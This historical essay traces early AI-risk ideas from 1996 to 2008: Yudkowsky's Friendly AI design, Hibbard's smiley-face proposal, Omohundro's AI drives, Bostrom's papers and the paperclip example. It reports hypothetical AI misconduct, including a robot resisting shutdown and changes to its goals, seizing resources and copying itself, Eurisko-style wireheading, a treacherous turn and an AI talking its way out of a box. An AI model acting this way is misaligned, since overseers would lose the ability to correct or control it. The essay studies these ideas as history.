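In June 1999, a reader asked Yudkowsky whether he had started building the AI, and he replied in *Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept* (1999) that it was his life goal. That November, he claimed to have invented the term "seed AI", for an AI that understands and can rewrite its own source code. He said he wasn't worried about it becoming humanity's nemesis, but other people on the list were. One reader of *Coding a Transhuman AI* agreed that nobody could impose lasting constraints on such a system, but asked why anyone should build something so dangerous. He suggested building a tool with similar abilities and no sentience.

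In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), Yudkowsky proposed a nonprofit called the Singularity Institute, which would fund a seed AI and provide legal and administrative support. His target date was 2010, though he preferred 2005. The plan began with an open-source AI architecture and an industry to develop it, whose first product would be software that helps people write programs. He first wanted to match Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program that invented its own problem-solving rules, which Yudkowsky considered the best AI built so far. The final program would run on rented supercomputers. He wrote that if governments tried to regulate AI, supporters should oppose or evade the rules, and the project might have to move to Australia or China.

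Yudkowsky wanted to prevent a catastrophe caused by nanotechnology. He thought a war fought with molecular machines could sterilise the Earth and that only a superintelligence could prevent it, so AI had to be built before nanotechnology. He trusted the engineer Eric Drexler's judgement that nanotechnology was feasible, and had only "the good amateur's grasp" of the subject himself. The institute therefore grew out of worry about human extinction, but it first planned to speed up the development of AI and only later warned about it.

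In May 2000 Yudkowsky finished a new version of *Coding a Transhuman AI* and told the list in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (2000) that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived". He hoped to take a printout to a gathering of the Foresight Institute, the nanotechnology organisation Drexler had co-founded. Conversations at the gathering led to the founding of the Singularity Institute in July.

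Muehlhauser later wrote that those conversations were about an organisation specialising in AI safety, but that doesn't fit what Yudkowsky published at the time. After the founding, Yudkowsky added a note to the 1999 plan marking the outdated parts. He had dropped the open-source project and perhaps the AI industry, because he now thought a private team could build a seed AI with fewer resources. Building a seed AI was still the aim when he last edited the page, in April 2001.

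### The design in Creating Friendly AI

In 2001 Yudkowsky took up the question of how to make a superintelligence benevolent. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* set out to describe the cognitive architecture a Friendly AI would need and to analyse how an AI's psychology might differ from a human's. He still expected to build a superintelligence that would become immensely powerful very quickly, but he no longer relied on intelligence alone to make it good.

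The main idea is that an AI should treat its own goals as possibly mistaken. If programmers write an ordinary program's goal badly, the program pursues the bad version. A Friendly AI treats its current goal as an estimate of something outside itself, roughly what its makers were trying to describe. Yudkowsky called this external reference semantics. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* summarises the design as an AI whose primary goal is to become more Friendly, and which uses Bayesian methods to refine its idea of what that means.

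Bayes's rule specifies how much a new piece of evidence should change the probability of a belief. Suppose the AI is 90 per cent sure that its makers want it to do A and gives a 10 per cent chance to B. It starts on A, and they object. If they would object 5 per cent of the time when A was right and 90 per cent of the time when B was right, the new probability of B is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.90 \times 0.05} = \frac{2}{3}$$

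The AI now has its own reason to change course, so nobody has to overpower it. A machine certain of A from the start would give B a probability of zero, and no objections could raise that probability.

Yudkowsky added a second check, which he called causal validity semantics. The AI can examine how it came to have its goals. If one resulted from a typing error or a confused programmer, the AI can discount it because the process that produced it went wrong. The AI can therefore help find its makers' mistakes, including those in the goals it already has.

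One failure the design had to prevent was wireheading, in which a system tampers with its own measure of success. Lenat had reported a case in the early 1980s, in which one of Eurisko's rules earned a very high score by adding its name to the list of creators of other successful rules. An AI whose goal is a high score has good reason to do this, but one whose goal is some state of the outside world can work out that changing the score won't bring about that state.

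In the other failure, which Yudkowsky called subgoal stomp, a means displaces the end it was supposed to serve. An AI that looks after patients might need more computing power to do it well, but if it came to value computing power for its own sake, it might take the power that keeps the hospital running. In a well-ordered goal system, the AI values a subgoal only because it predicts that the subgoal will help with the main goal, and stops valuing it as soon as that prediction changes. But this doesn't help if the main goal itself is wrong, so Wiener's bottle factory could still ruin its owner even with perfectly ordered subgoals.

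The design has a central gap, because it works only if the AI already understands what its makers' words and objections are evidence of. If the AI misunderstands that, even careful updating will lead it towards the wrong target. It may also stop listening to its makers once it is confident enough of what they meant, whether or not it is right. Nobody could test the design in 2001, since no AI came close to having the abilities it assumes. Still, the design went further than Good's 1982 proposal that a machine work out theories of ethics from examples, because Good had not explained why the machine would let anyone correct its theory.

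### Muehlhauser's nine problems

In his 2012 narrative history, Muehlhauser listed nine problems that Yudkowsky had tackled in *Creating Friendly AI* but that had not been tackled in mainstream machine ethics, the academic study of how machines should behave morally. The table compares Muehlhauser's list with earlier work.

| Problem | Meaning | Earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| Radically self-improving AI | A machine redesigns itself again and again | Good, 1959 |
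| AI as an existential risk | AI could end humanity | Good, 1959; Moravec, 1988 |
| Hard takeoff | AI passes the human level very quickly | Good, 1965; Vinge, 1993 |
| Goal content, acquisition and structure | What an AI wants, how it learned to and how its goals fit together all affect each other | Partly in Good, 1982 |
| Wireheading | The AI tampers with its measure of success | Lenat's Eurisko, early 1980s |
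| Subgoal stomp | A means displaces the end | Wiener's examples are related |
| External reference semantics | The AI treats its goal as an estimate of something outside itself | None among the pre-1996 warnings |
| Causal validity semantics | The AI checks whether its goals came from a faulty process | None among the pre-1996 warnings |
| Selective support | Promoting safer technologies ahead of more dangerous ones | Yudkowsky's own 1999 plan |

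Among the writers covered so far, Yudkowsky was clearly first on two of the nine items on Muehlhauser's list, and he has a reasonable claim to two or three more. Muehlhauser's statement may still be accurate, because he compared Yudkowsky only with machine ethics, a field that was just taking shape in 2001. Good and Vinge were not part of that field, so the comparison left out their work. As head of the institute, Muehlhauser also had a reason to choose a flattering comparison. The last item supports Yudkowsky's priority over Bostrom on one idea, which Muehlhauser notes Bostrom published in 2002 as "differential technological development".

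The early praise came from people who had ties to Yudkowsky or soon would. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who promoted work on general intelligence, called *Creating Friendly AI* "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". He later co-edited the book for which Yudkowsky wrote his next long paper. Drexler wrote that the institute had "begun to fill in" one of the greatest blank spots in the picture of humanity's future. Yudkowsky had been signing his e-mails as a senior associate of Drexler's Foresight Institute. Both men knew the subject well, and their praise shows that Yudkowsky had impressed specialists on the edge of academic AI, though not that university researchers were reading him.

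Yudkowsky came to criticize this work more harshly than Goertzel or Drexler did. According to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, he has said he considers most of what he wrote before 2002 obsolete. That covers *Creating Friendly AI* and everything before it.

### When Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky went from favoring speed to favoring caution over several years. In late 1999 he was unworried about seed AI. In 2001 he published a long analysis of how to make a seed AI safe, though the institute still planned to build one. In essays from 2008, later collected as *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, he wrote that in 2001 he had been giving up his old view piece by piece without admitting he had been wrong. His choice of 2002 as the cut-off for his obsolete work suggests that the decisive break came around then or soon after.

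Evolutionary psychology gave him one reason to change. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), the paper for Goertzel's book, Yudkowsky based his account of intelligence on the work of Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who explain the human mind as a collection of specialised mechanisms that evolved to solve particular problems. If human kindness came from mechanisms like these, an AI without them could be highly intelligent without being kind. Bostrom had made the same point about machine psychology in 1998.

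By 2004 Yudkowsky no longer expected a superintelligence to find the right values by itself. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) updated the part of his theory that defined what a Friendly AI should aim for. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. It would act on those wishes where they converged, so one group's wishes would not simply override another's. He warned readers that the text would soon be out of date, then added that it had become so in two days.

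The proposal treats people, rather than the universe, as the source of morality. In 1998 Yudkowsky had wanted a superintelligence to discover what was good, whatever that meant for humanity. Now he wanted it to discover what humanity would want on reflection. Philosophers had already defined a person's good in a similar way. In 1986, for example, Peter Railton proposed that it is what a fully informed version of that person would want for them. Yudkowsky applied the idea to the whole species and wanted a machine to work out the answer. He didn't specify how much agreement would be enough, and he offered the proposal as a design philosophy, without a method for building it.

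*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* says it is unclear when the institute itself shifted to safety. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues later wrote in a statement of purpose, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, that the institute aimed to reduce the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. They began by crediting the idea of such an explosion to Good.

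### What was borrowed and what was new

Yudkowsky took most of the big ideas in these texts from other people. He took his subject from Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity, and the fast route from a superintelligent program to physical power from Drexler. Part of his early account of how goals go wrong came from fiction. He built the correctable goal system from Bayesian probability, which was standard mathematics. He named many of these sources himself, often in the same e-mail as the argument. Two of the changes that mattered most to his later position also have parallels in Bostrom's 1998 comment that intelligence does not guarantee good goals and that whoever builds a superintelligence can influence its values.

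His own contribution was to combine these ideas into a design problem and work on it at length. Good and Minsky had each given the danger a few paragraphs. Yudkowsky wrote a book-length answer to the question of what goals a machine would need to rewrite itself many times and still accept correction. His idea that an AI should treat its own goals as fallible evidence of what its makers meant appears to be new, at least compared with the earlier warnings. This is good evidence that he helped turn the worry into a technical question, but weaker evidence that he gave later researchers their methods, since he has since called the design he published in 2001 obsolete.

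## Contemporaries who worked on the problem from 1996 to 2008

Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher who later tried to build artificial brains, published a paper on the moral problems of ultraintelligent machines in 1990, when Yudkowsky was about ten. Robin Hanson published his first analysis of an economy of machine minds in 1994. Neither could have got the subject from Yudkowsky. Bill Joy, a well-known computer scientist, wrote about it in 2000, and Bill Hibbard, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin, did so in 2001, both apparently without Yudkowsky's help. Bostrom, Goertzel, Steve Omohundro and Shane Legg knew Yudkowsky or his writing by the time they did their main work on AI risk. Many of them also knew each other, so it is often impossible to say who gave an idea to whom.

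### De Garis, Hanson and Joy

De Garis called the machines "artilects", short for "artificial intellects". He expected humanity to split into Cosmists, who would want to build them, and Terrans, who would go to war to prevent it, and he thought the war could kill billions. His book *The Artilect War* came out in 2005. He was more afraid of people fighting over the machines than of the machines being given a badly chosen goal, and he kept trying to build them.

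In March 2008 de Garis spoke at AGI-08, a conference in Memphis for about 130 researchers interested in building AGI. He asked the audience whether they would still go "full speed ahead" if AGI was very likely to cause human extinction. Omohundro, an AI researcher who was there, told a transhumanist meeting later that month that he had expected nobody to raise a hand, but half the audience did. His talk is posted on the same page as his *Creating a Cooperative Future* (2009). A show of hands is a crude measure, and some people may have been joking. Still, the Singularity Institute was nearly eight years old, and it had evidently not persuaded many of the researchers closest to its own interests.

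Hanson studied what machine minds would do to wages and growth. His 1994 article, *If Uploads Come First*, argued that if software copies of human brains could be duplicated cheaply, so many would compete for work that wages would fall towards the cost of running one. In a 1998 paper on economic growth, he extended the analysis to machine intelligence in general. He argued that machines would at first do only a few jobs, and people in the remaining jobs would earn more because the machines made them more productive. Once machines could do nearly every job, nobody would pay a person more than the machine cost, so wages would fall as fast as computer prices, while the economy would grow at least ten times faster than before.

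This danger differs from Yudkowsky's because, in Hanson's model, people can lose their livelihoods even if every machine does exactly what its owner wants. Hanson had joined the Extropians list when it started in 1991, and he criticized Yudkowsky's growth argument in 1998. He therefore knew Yudkowsky's ideas well, but his economics shows no sign of their influence. The two were still arguing about the speed of an AI takeoff in 2008.

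Joy reached far more people than the others. He had co-founded Sun Microsystems and was its chief scientist when Wired published his essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in April 2000, three months before the Singularity Institute was founded. He warned that robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology could copy themselves, so one accident or one malicious person could do unlimited damage. He proposed that people give up research into the most dangerous technologies.

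Joy said his alarm began with a 1998 conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and he also drew on Moravec and Drexler. He didn't mention Yudkowsky, who at the time planned to build a superintelligence as soon as possible. Joy didn't start an organisation or propose a technical way to make a machine safe, but his essay shows that a prominent engineer could reach the worry from the same sources as Yudkowsky and publish it in a leading magazine.

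### Bostrom's papers up to 2002

Bostrom joined the Extropians list in 1995, a year before Yudkowsky's first essays. In his 1998 paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, he argued that superhuman AI could arrive within the first third of the 21st century. He based this on estimates of the brain's computing power, between $10^{14}$ and $10^{17}$ operations a second, and of when computers would match it. The paper is mostly about when AI will arrive, so Muehlhauser left it out of *AI Risk & Opportunity*, which excludes such predictions.

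Bostrom turned to the danger in *Existential Risks*, which he drafted in 2001 and published in 2002. He defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically limit its potential. He listed candidates including nuclear war, misuse of nanotechnology and a badly programmed superintelligence. In his example of the last, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it kills that person in the process of turning the solar system into a giant calculating device.

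Bostrom explained this as a subgoal that the programmers had mistakenly made into the supergoal. Yudkowsky had used similar vocabulary in *Creating Friendly AI* to describe much the same confusion of means and ends, which he called "subgoal stomp". Both men were drafting in 2001 and had been on the same mailing list for years, so either could have gotten the idea from the other, or from someone else there. The broader framing of AI as one of a class of risks that could each end humanity's prospects is more clearly Bostrom's. It gave philosophers and policy researchers a reason to study AI without first accepting Yudkowsky's theory of minds.

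### What the mailing-list archives can show

Researchers should be able to settle some of these questions with the Extropians archive, but for years it was hard to search. Muehlhauser took his copy from a website whose settings excluded it from search engines, so nobody could find the posts with an ordinary search until a LessWrong reader put up a mirror in 2012. The public posts begin in 1996, so the list's first five years are still missing.

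The gap in the surviving record covers the years before Yudkowsky arrived, when Hanson, Max More and others were already discussing intelligent machines. Because his first posts appear near the start of that record, a reader could easily mistake him for the person who first raised subjects that the list had been debating for years.

The archive of SL4, Yudkowsky's own list, has a different bias. It preserves long arguments about Friendly AI, including objections that his essays leave out, and shows him testing and defending his ideas almost daily. But most subscribers came because they were interested in his work, so the archive can't show how many people had reached the same worry elsewhere. Many people also read several lists, so one argument can appear in several archives and look like it came from separate communities. When Hibbard objected to one of Yudkowsky's draft chapters in June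 2006, he sent the message to SL4 and three others: a transhumanist list, the Extropians' successor list and an AGI list.

### Hibbard's proposal and the smiley faces

Hibbard published his proposal in a computer graphics newsletter in early 2001, a few months before *Creating Friendly AI*. Engineers would first train a fairly simple machine to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then use what it learned as the basic values of a more intelligent machine. This second machine would use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act in ways that earn it more reward. It would be rewarded for making people happy and punished for making them unhappy.

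Hibbard's disagreement with Yudkowsky became public in May 2003 with his *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard 2003). He objected that the institute's design left words such as "good", "valid" and "mistaken" undefined, so whoever built the machine could make them mean anything. He also thought the institute was naive about power. He argued that the most dangerous AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers owned by corporations and governments, which would choose values that served their own profits or military strength. He believed only a public movement and government regulation could stop them.

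In the thread *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003), Goertzel thought the main disagreement was over how fast AI would improve. People who expected a sudden leap by one self-improving project saw little for regulators to do, while people who expected gradual progress could imagine a government agency keeping up with it. Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one enforceable regulation that would improve the chances of a safe outcome. Hibbard answered that his argument relied on the high probability that AI would be unsafe without regulation, and he later supplied a draft rule.

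Yudkowsky's technical objection was more damaging. He pointed out that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" with happy expressions would satisfy a goal defined by happy expressions. He added that the design would seem to work until the AI was strong enough to replace people with the mannequins, so testing a weaker version would not reveal the flaw. Yudkowsky had clearly described this pattern by 2003, before Bostrom made it famous as the "treacherous turn".

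Hibbard replied that any real intelligence has a model of the world, and would learn to connect human happiness with families, freedom, food and friends. He argued that a baby starts with simple values about warmth and milk and grows to love its mother. He also wrote that he enjoyed hearing happiness in his wife's voice, but it never occurred to him to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

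Hibbard and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether learning changes a machine's values. A better model of the world lets a machine distinguish a mannequin from a person, but the difference won't matter to its goals if its reward depends only on smiles. Hibbard assumed that a machine's values would grow richer with its understanding, as children's seem to, while Yudkowsky assumed they would stay as the designers built them. Human development supports Hibbard's assumption only if the machine shares whatever in a child's brain makes values grow that way, and he gave no reason to expect that it would.

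The argument resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft in which he asked whether Hibbard's machine would fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. In *Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) objected that a recogniser better than any human would not be fooled by such pictures, and that Yudkowsky was assuming a poor implementation. Yudkowsky replied that by that standard anyone could claim to have solved Friendly AI with "a computer program" and call the choice of program an implementation issue.

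Hibbard also complained that the draft attacked a design he had already replaced. In 2004 he had proposed that the machine keep updating its model of what human happiness looks like, guided by the people it currently recognised as human. This improved on a fixed recogniser and came a year after Yudkowsky's criticism, though Hibbard's stated reason was that the world changes. But the machine could still corrupt its standard by influencing who counted as human or what those people agreed to.

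Hibbard's influence on Yudkowsky is harder to see. Hibbard (2005) said in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* that the institute's newer theory had removed the undefined words he had complained about. Yudkowsky may have made that change because of Hibbard's criticism or for other reasons. Either way, Hibbard had asked how to give a superintelligent machine values that are safe for people and published a technical answer before *Creating Friendly AI* came out. That weakens the claim that Yudkowsky framed the technical problem alone, even if Yudkowsky understood its difficulty better.

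### Goertzel's recollections and Legg's thesis

Goertzel knew Yudkowsky throughout this period and disagreed with him for most of it. Clark (2025), in *Why Yudkowsky is probably wrong*, remembers being on the same mailing list as both men in the late 1990s. Clark recommends Goertzel's essay *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, in which Goertzel recalls Yudkowsky visiting his New York company, Webmind, in 2000 to persuade its staff to stop building AGI, or at least to think hard about safety. During the visit, Yudkowsky showed him Flare, a programming language he was developing to create AGI himself.

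The second half of this memory fits the documents better than the first. In late 1999 Yudkowsky was unworried about seed AI, and in July 2000 he helped start an institute to build one. He may have been more anxious in person than in print, or Goertzel may have merged the visit with later conversations after 25 years. *Creating Friendly AI* supports an early acquaintance, since the endorsement Yudkowsky printed there identifies Goertzel as Webmind's chief technology officer.

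Goertzel later became head of research at the Singularity Institute, in the early 2000s as he remembers it, and left after what he calls friendly disagreement on many fundamentals. He thought the institute went from saying that AGI might kill everyone to saying that it almost certainly would, without a good argument for the change. One of its arguments was that a mind chosen at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about people. Goertzel accepted that, but replied that developers won't choose a mind at random, because they will start from systems built to serve people and shaped by human culture. Although he worked at the institute, by his own account he mostly didn't adopt its founder's views.

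He nevertheless writes that reading Yudkowsky's collected essays gives the clear sense that "every single idea" in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had appeared there earlier and more thoroughly. Praise from an opponent deserves some weight, and most of the essays did come out years before Bostrom's book. But he overlooks Bostrom's own earlier work. Bostrom wrote about a superintelligence obsessed with park benches in 1998, when Yudkowsky still expected such a mind to find better goals for itself.

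Legg had worked for Goertzel at Webmind, and he had certainly met Yudkowsky's ideas by 2006, when he argued on his blog that nobody could prove a powerful AI to be Friendly. He finished his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, in Switzerland in 2008, two years before he co-founded the AI company DeepMind. The thesis develops a definition of intelligence that he had worked out with his supervisor, Marcus Hutter:

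$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is an agent and $E$ is the set of all environments, or tasks, it might face. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\mu$. An environment that takes 3 bits to describe counts for $1/8$, and one that takes 10 bits counts for $1/1024$. By this definition, an agent is intelligent if it earns a lot of reward across many environments, with simple ones counting most.

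The formula doesn't depend on what the rewards are for, so a very intelligent agent could be pursuing something terrible. At the end of the thesis, Legg wrote that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power and that people should prepare for it. The mathematics came from Hutter, Solomonoff and Kolmogorov, with no visible contribution from Yudkowsky. The warning is harder to trace, because by 2008 Legg had spent years reading people in the same network as Yudkowsky and arguing with them. A Canadian organization with the same name as the Singularity Institute gave Legg a $10,000 prize.

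### Omohundro's argument about AI drives

Omohundro supplied what Good's story about the off switch had left out, a reason why a machine would want to stay on. He called the tendencies in question "drives". Omohundro (2008) opened the paper with a robot that only plays chess, and claimed that without special precautions it would resist being turned off, break into other computers to copy itself, and take resources without regard for anyone's safety. Nobody would have programmed it to do these things. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the argument in roughly these steps:

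1. An intelligent system has some goal and takes the actions most likely to achieve it. It doesn't matter what the goal is or how engineers built the system.
2. Improving its own software or hardware will help it in everything it does afterwards, so it has a strong reason to improve itself. It must first understand itself and make its goals explicit, because a careless change could turn its future self against them.
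3. It has a reason to remove inconsistencies from its preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will pay to travel in circles for ever. An agent that avoids all such losses behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function, a numerical score for how good each outcome is.
4. It will protect that utility function, since it judges every possible change by the function it has now.
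5. It will protect itself, because a robot that is switched off plays no more chess.
6. It will gather space, time, energy and matter, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more of them.

Step 4 is the least intuitive. Suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 more games of chess if it keeps its goal $U$, and only 600 if its owner gives it a new goal $U'$ that also rewards draughts. It compares

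$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{keep } U] = 1000 \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{adopt } U'] = 600$$

and resists the change. It would be perfectly content with $U'$ afterwards, but $U'$ has no part in the decision. The same sum explains step 5. Shutdown means no more wins, so the robot will resist it whenever resistance costs less than the games it would otherwise lose.

Omohundro described three unusual exceptions to step 4. A system might have a goal that refers to its own utility function, or it might delete parts of the function to save storage. Carl Shulman, who later worked at the Singularity Institute, contributed the third, in which a system might deliberately adopt a desire for revenge and show it to its rivals, because a threat deters them only if they believe it. A later version, *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), describes a very poor system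 that might accept payment to promote a marketer's products.

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, says his nine-year-old nephew could follow the chess example, but people in his audiences stood up and screamed at him. Some opposition comes from reading the claim too broadly. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post on a Utrecht University site, treats the argument as being about AIs "of the kind we already have". An ordinary chess program has no representation of off switches and no goals beyond the board, but Omohundro's argument requires a system that can predict how its actions will affect the world and its own future.

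A better objection is that the economics in step 3 does not specify what the utility function contains. A machine could be consistent and still place a high value on letting people switch it off. The drives follow only for goals that survival and resources help to achieve, which covers most goals but not all. Omohundro allowed for this in the abstract of *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), defining drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", which leaves designers room to counteract them.

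It is hard to say how much of this came from Yudkowsky. Omohundro based his earlier analysis, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), on von Neumann's economics, which anyone could have drawn on. But he presented it at the institute's conference in September 2007, to an audience of about 1,000. By October he was on the institute's advisory board, according to his *The Singularity Summit 2007* (2007). Some details, including the remedy for wireheading, also overlap with *Creating Friendly AI*.

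Yudkowsky had described several ways a particular design could go wrong, whereas Omohundro argued that nearly every design would go wrong in the same few ways. Researchers at Yudkowsky's own institute later credited the argument to Omohundro, and so did Bostrom, who refined it in 2012.

### Independent work and shared work

The table sorts the eight men by how likely they were to have got the subject from Yudkowsky.

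| Person | Main early work on the subject | Had he met Yudkowsky's ideas? | Did he take anything from them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Garis | 1990 | No | No |
| Hanson | 1994 and 1998 | Not before the first paper | Nothing visible |
| Joy | 2000 | No sign of it | Nothing visible |
| Hibbard | 2001 | No sign of it before 2003 | Perhaps his 2004 revision |
| Bostrom | 1998 and 2002 | Yes, through the Extropians list | Possibly the subgoal problem |
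| Goertzel | Exchanges from 2000 onwards | Yes | Mostly disagreed |
| Omohundro | 2007 and 2008 | Yes, as an adviser to the institute | Unclear |
| Legg | 2008 | Yes | Nothing visible in the mathematics |

Four of the eight seem to have reached the problem independently within about eleven years, so people would probably have been concerned about intelligent machines around 2000 even without Yudkowsky. But none of those four built an organisation around the problem, and only Hibbard proposed a technical way to make a superintelligence safe.

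People who worked independently of Yudkowsky could still have been influenced by the same authors. Joy and Yudkowsky both drew on Moravec and Drexler, and Hanson had read a draft of Drexler's book on nanotechnology in 1984. If the same few authors prompted most of these people, their work counts for less than four separate discoveries, though the common source would still be someone other than Yudkowsky.

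## Exchanges between the Future of Humanity Institute and the Singularity Institute

FHI's initial funding was unrelated to the Singularity Institute. Ough's history in the magazine Asterisk, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, traces the institute's start to James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist who gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005. A small part of that gift funded Bostrom's institute, initially for three years. According to the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), the Martin School provided 60 per cent of its funding up to 2016, a reinsurance company gave another 20 per cent, and private donors gave the rest. FHI therefore had separate origins, so not every later organisation in the field came from the Singularity Institute.

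People at the two institutes had ties that predated FHI's opening in 2005. Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, one of his first hires, had both been on the Extropians list with Yudkowsky. In 2004, the Singularity Institute's new executive director, Tyler Emerson, recruited Bostrom as an adviser.

AI was also not FHI's main focus at first. The institute began with three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and its first big project was an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement. Sandberg writes that AI was among the risks that most worried FHI's members but became a core part of their research only around 2010. By then Yudkowsky had been writing about Friendly AI for almost a decade.

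### A blog, a book and a joint chapter

FHI launched Overcoming Bias as a group blog in November 2006. Hanson, an FHI research associate, and Yudkowsky, who worked for the Singularity Institute, wrote most of it. Bostrom also used the blog, for example to propose a "parliamentary" approach to acting when unsure which moral theory is right. Some readers presumably came for Hanson's economics or the Oxford connection and discovered Yudkowsky's essays.

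Readers of the blog Overcoming Bias also saw Yudkowsky's views challenged. In 2008 he and Robin Hanson argued there about whether a single AI project could suddenly leap ahead of the rest of the world, which Yudkowsky thought likely and Hanson did not. In the book of the debate, their posts mostly alternate for more than 370 pages.

Bostrom also helped Yudkowsky reach academic readers. Yudkowsky wrote two chapters of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković and Oxford University Press published in 2008. Yudkowsky had drafted both chapters in 2006. One is about the biases that distort people's judgement of very large risks, and the other treats AI as both a danger and a possible protection against other dangers. The book also covered asteroids, nuclear war and nanotechnology, so a reader could take AI as one serious risk among several. Yudkowsky also spoke at FHI's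 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks.

In January 2006 Yudkowsky wrote that, as far as he could tell, there were no major works on his topic to cite. Bostrom had published a paper on it three years earlier, but it was only six pages long, and Yudkowsky may not have considered it major. Yudkowsky cited little of anyone's work in those years, so the ideas he got from Bostrom are harder to trace than the ideas Bostrom got from him.

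The two men wrote one chapter together. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, drafted it for a Cambridge University Press handbook that came out in 2014. It has five sections:

1. Ethical problems with AI in the near future.
2. The safety of systems that approach human intelligence.
3. Whether and when an AI has moral status.
4. How AIs might differ from people in ways that matter to ethics.
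5. How to ensure that machines more intelligent than people use that intelligence for good.

Only the second and fifth sections are mainly about safety. The authors are listed alphabetically, so the order does not show who did more of the work.

By 2012 the institutes were collaborating regularly. A photograph from that December shows members of both at breakfast after a conference, discussing plans. Shulman, who had worked for the Singularity Institute, later wrote several papers with FHI's researchers. In one, he, Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong modelled a race between AI projects and found that a winner-takes-all contest can push competitors to neglect safety precautions.

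### Who thought of the paperclips?

The field's best-known thought experiment is a superintelligence that turns the world into paperclips. Ough credits it to Bostrom, who used it twice in his six-page paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). The paper first gives making paperclips as an example of a completely arbitrary goal, which the machine would resist any attempt to change. Later, it describes well-meaning programmers who make "a big mistake" in designing a goal system, and the resulting machine converts the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories.

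Yudkowsky remembers the paperclip example as his own. LessWrong's wiki page *Paperclip Maximizer* at first credited Bostrom, then conversations between the two men around 2003, and finally a message from Yudkowsky to the Extropians list. These edits show that opinion on the site changed, but they are poor evidence of what happened in 2003.

The dates are too close to settle who first used the paperclip example. Yudkowsky mentioned paperclips in a post in March 2003, and Bostrom presented his paper that August. Bostrom must have submitted the paper some months before, and may have written it in late 2002. Yudkowsky thinks he used the example even earlier, and in February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find the message.

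Even if Yudkowsky came up with the paperclip example, it illustrated a point that Bostrom had already made in 1998, using park benches.

According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky has since said that he meant the paperclip example to illustrate what is now called inner alignment failure. The makers try to give the AI one goal, but its internal processes settle on another that looks arbitrary to people, such as making tiny molecular shapes. People usually take the example as a warning about careless instructions, in which somebody asks for paperclips and gets far too many, so the editors have renamed it the "squiggle maximizer".

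Bostrom's 2003 text gives Yudkowsky some support, because nobody in it asks for paperclips. But a mistake in designing a goal system could be of either kind. Bostrom later told the story as one of bad instructions in *Superintelligence*, where the owners of a factory give the machine that runs it the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* explains that more modest orders don't necessarily help. A machine told to make exactly one million paperclips can never be certain that it has counted correctly, so it has a reason to turn the planet into counting equipment.

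### What else was in the 2003 paper

Two of the ten references in the online version of Bostrom's paper are to Yudkowsky. Bostrom cites *Creating Friendly AI* where he says that a superintelligence's top goal should be "friendliness". He also cites Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment as preliminary evidence that a confined superintelligence could talk its way out. Vinge had made the same argument in 1993, and Yudkowsky tested it by playing the AI in a text conversation and trying to persuade another person, who played its guard, to release it.

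The paper also contains an idea that Yudkowsky became known for a year later. Bostrom suggested that people who are unsure how to judge an outcome could ask a superintelligence how they would judge it if they had more intelligence, a better memory and a very long time to think. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky based the machine's goal on a similar question about humanity as a whole. Yudkowsky's version is more ambitious, but Bostrom's appeared in print first. Either man could have taken the idea from philosophers such as Railton.

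### Which technology should come first?

Yudkowsky proposed "selective support", the policy of promoting safer technologies first, in 2001, a year before Bostrom presented the same idea as "differential technological development". Yudkowsky had already applied it in his 1999 plan to build a superintelligence before nanotechnology arrived. Sandberg lists Bostrom's version among concepts "originally invented at FHI", but his footnote dates it to 2002, three years before FHI existed.

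In 2003 Bostrom reached the same conclusion about nanotechnology as Yudkowsky had in 1999, for much the same reason. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive it and then survive superintelligence as well. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it can deal with nanotechnology. Suppose the chance of disaster is $n$ from nanotechnology and $s$ from a superintelligence that people build slowly and carefully. Building it sooner raises the second risk to $s'$. Sooner is better if

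$$1 - s' > (1-n)(1-s)$$

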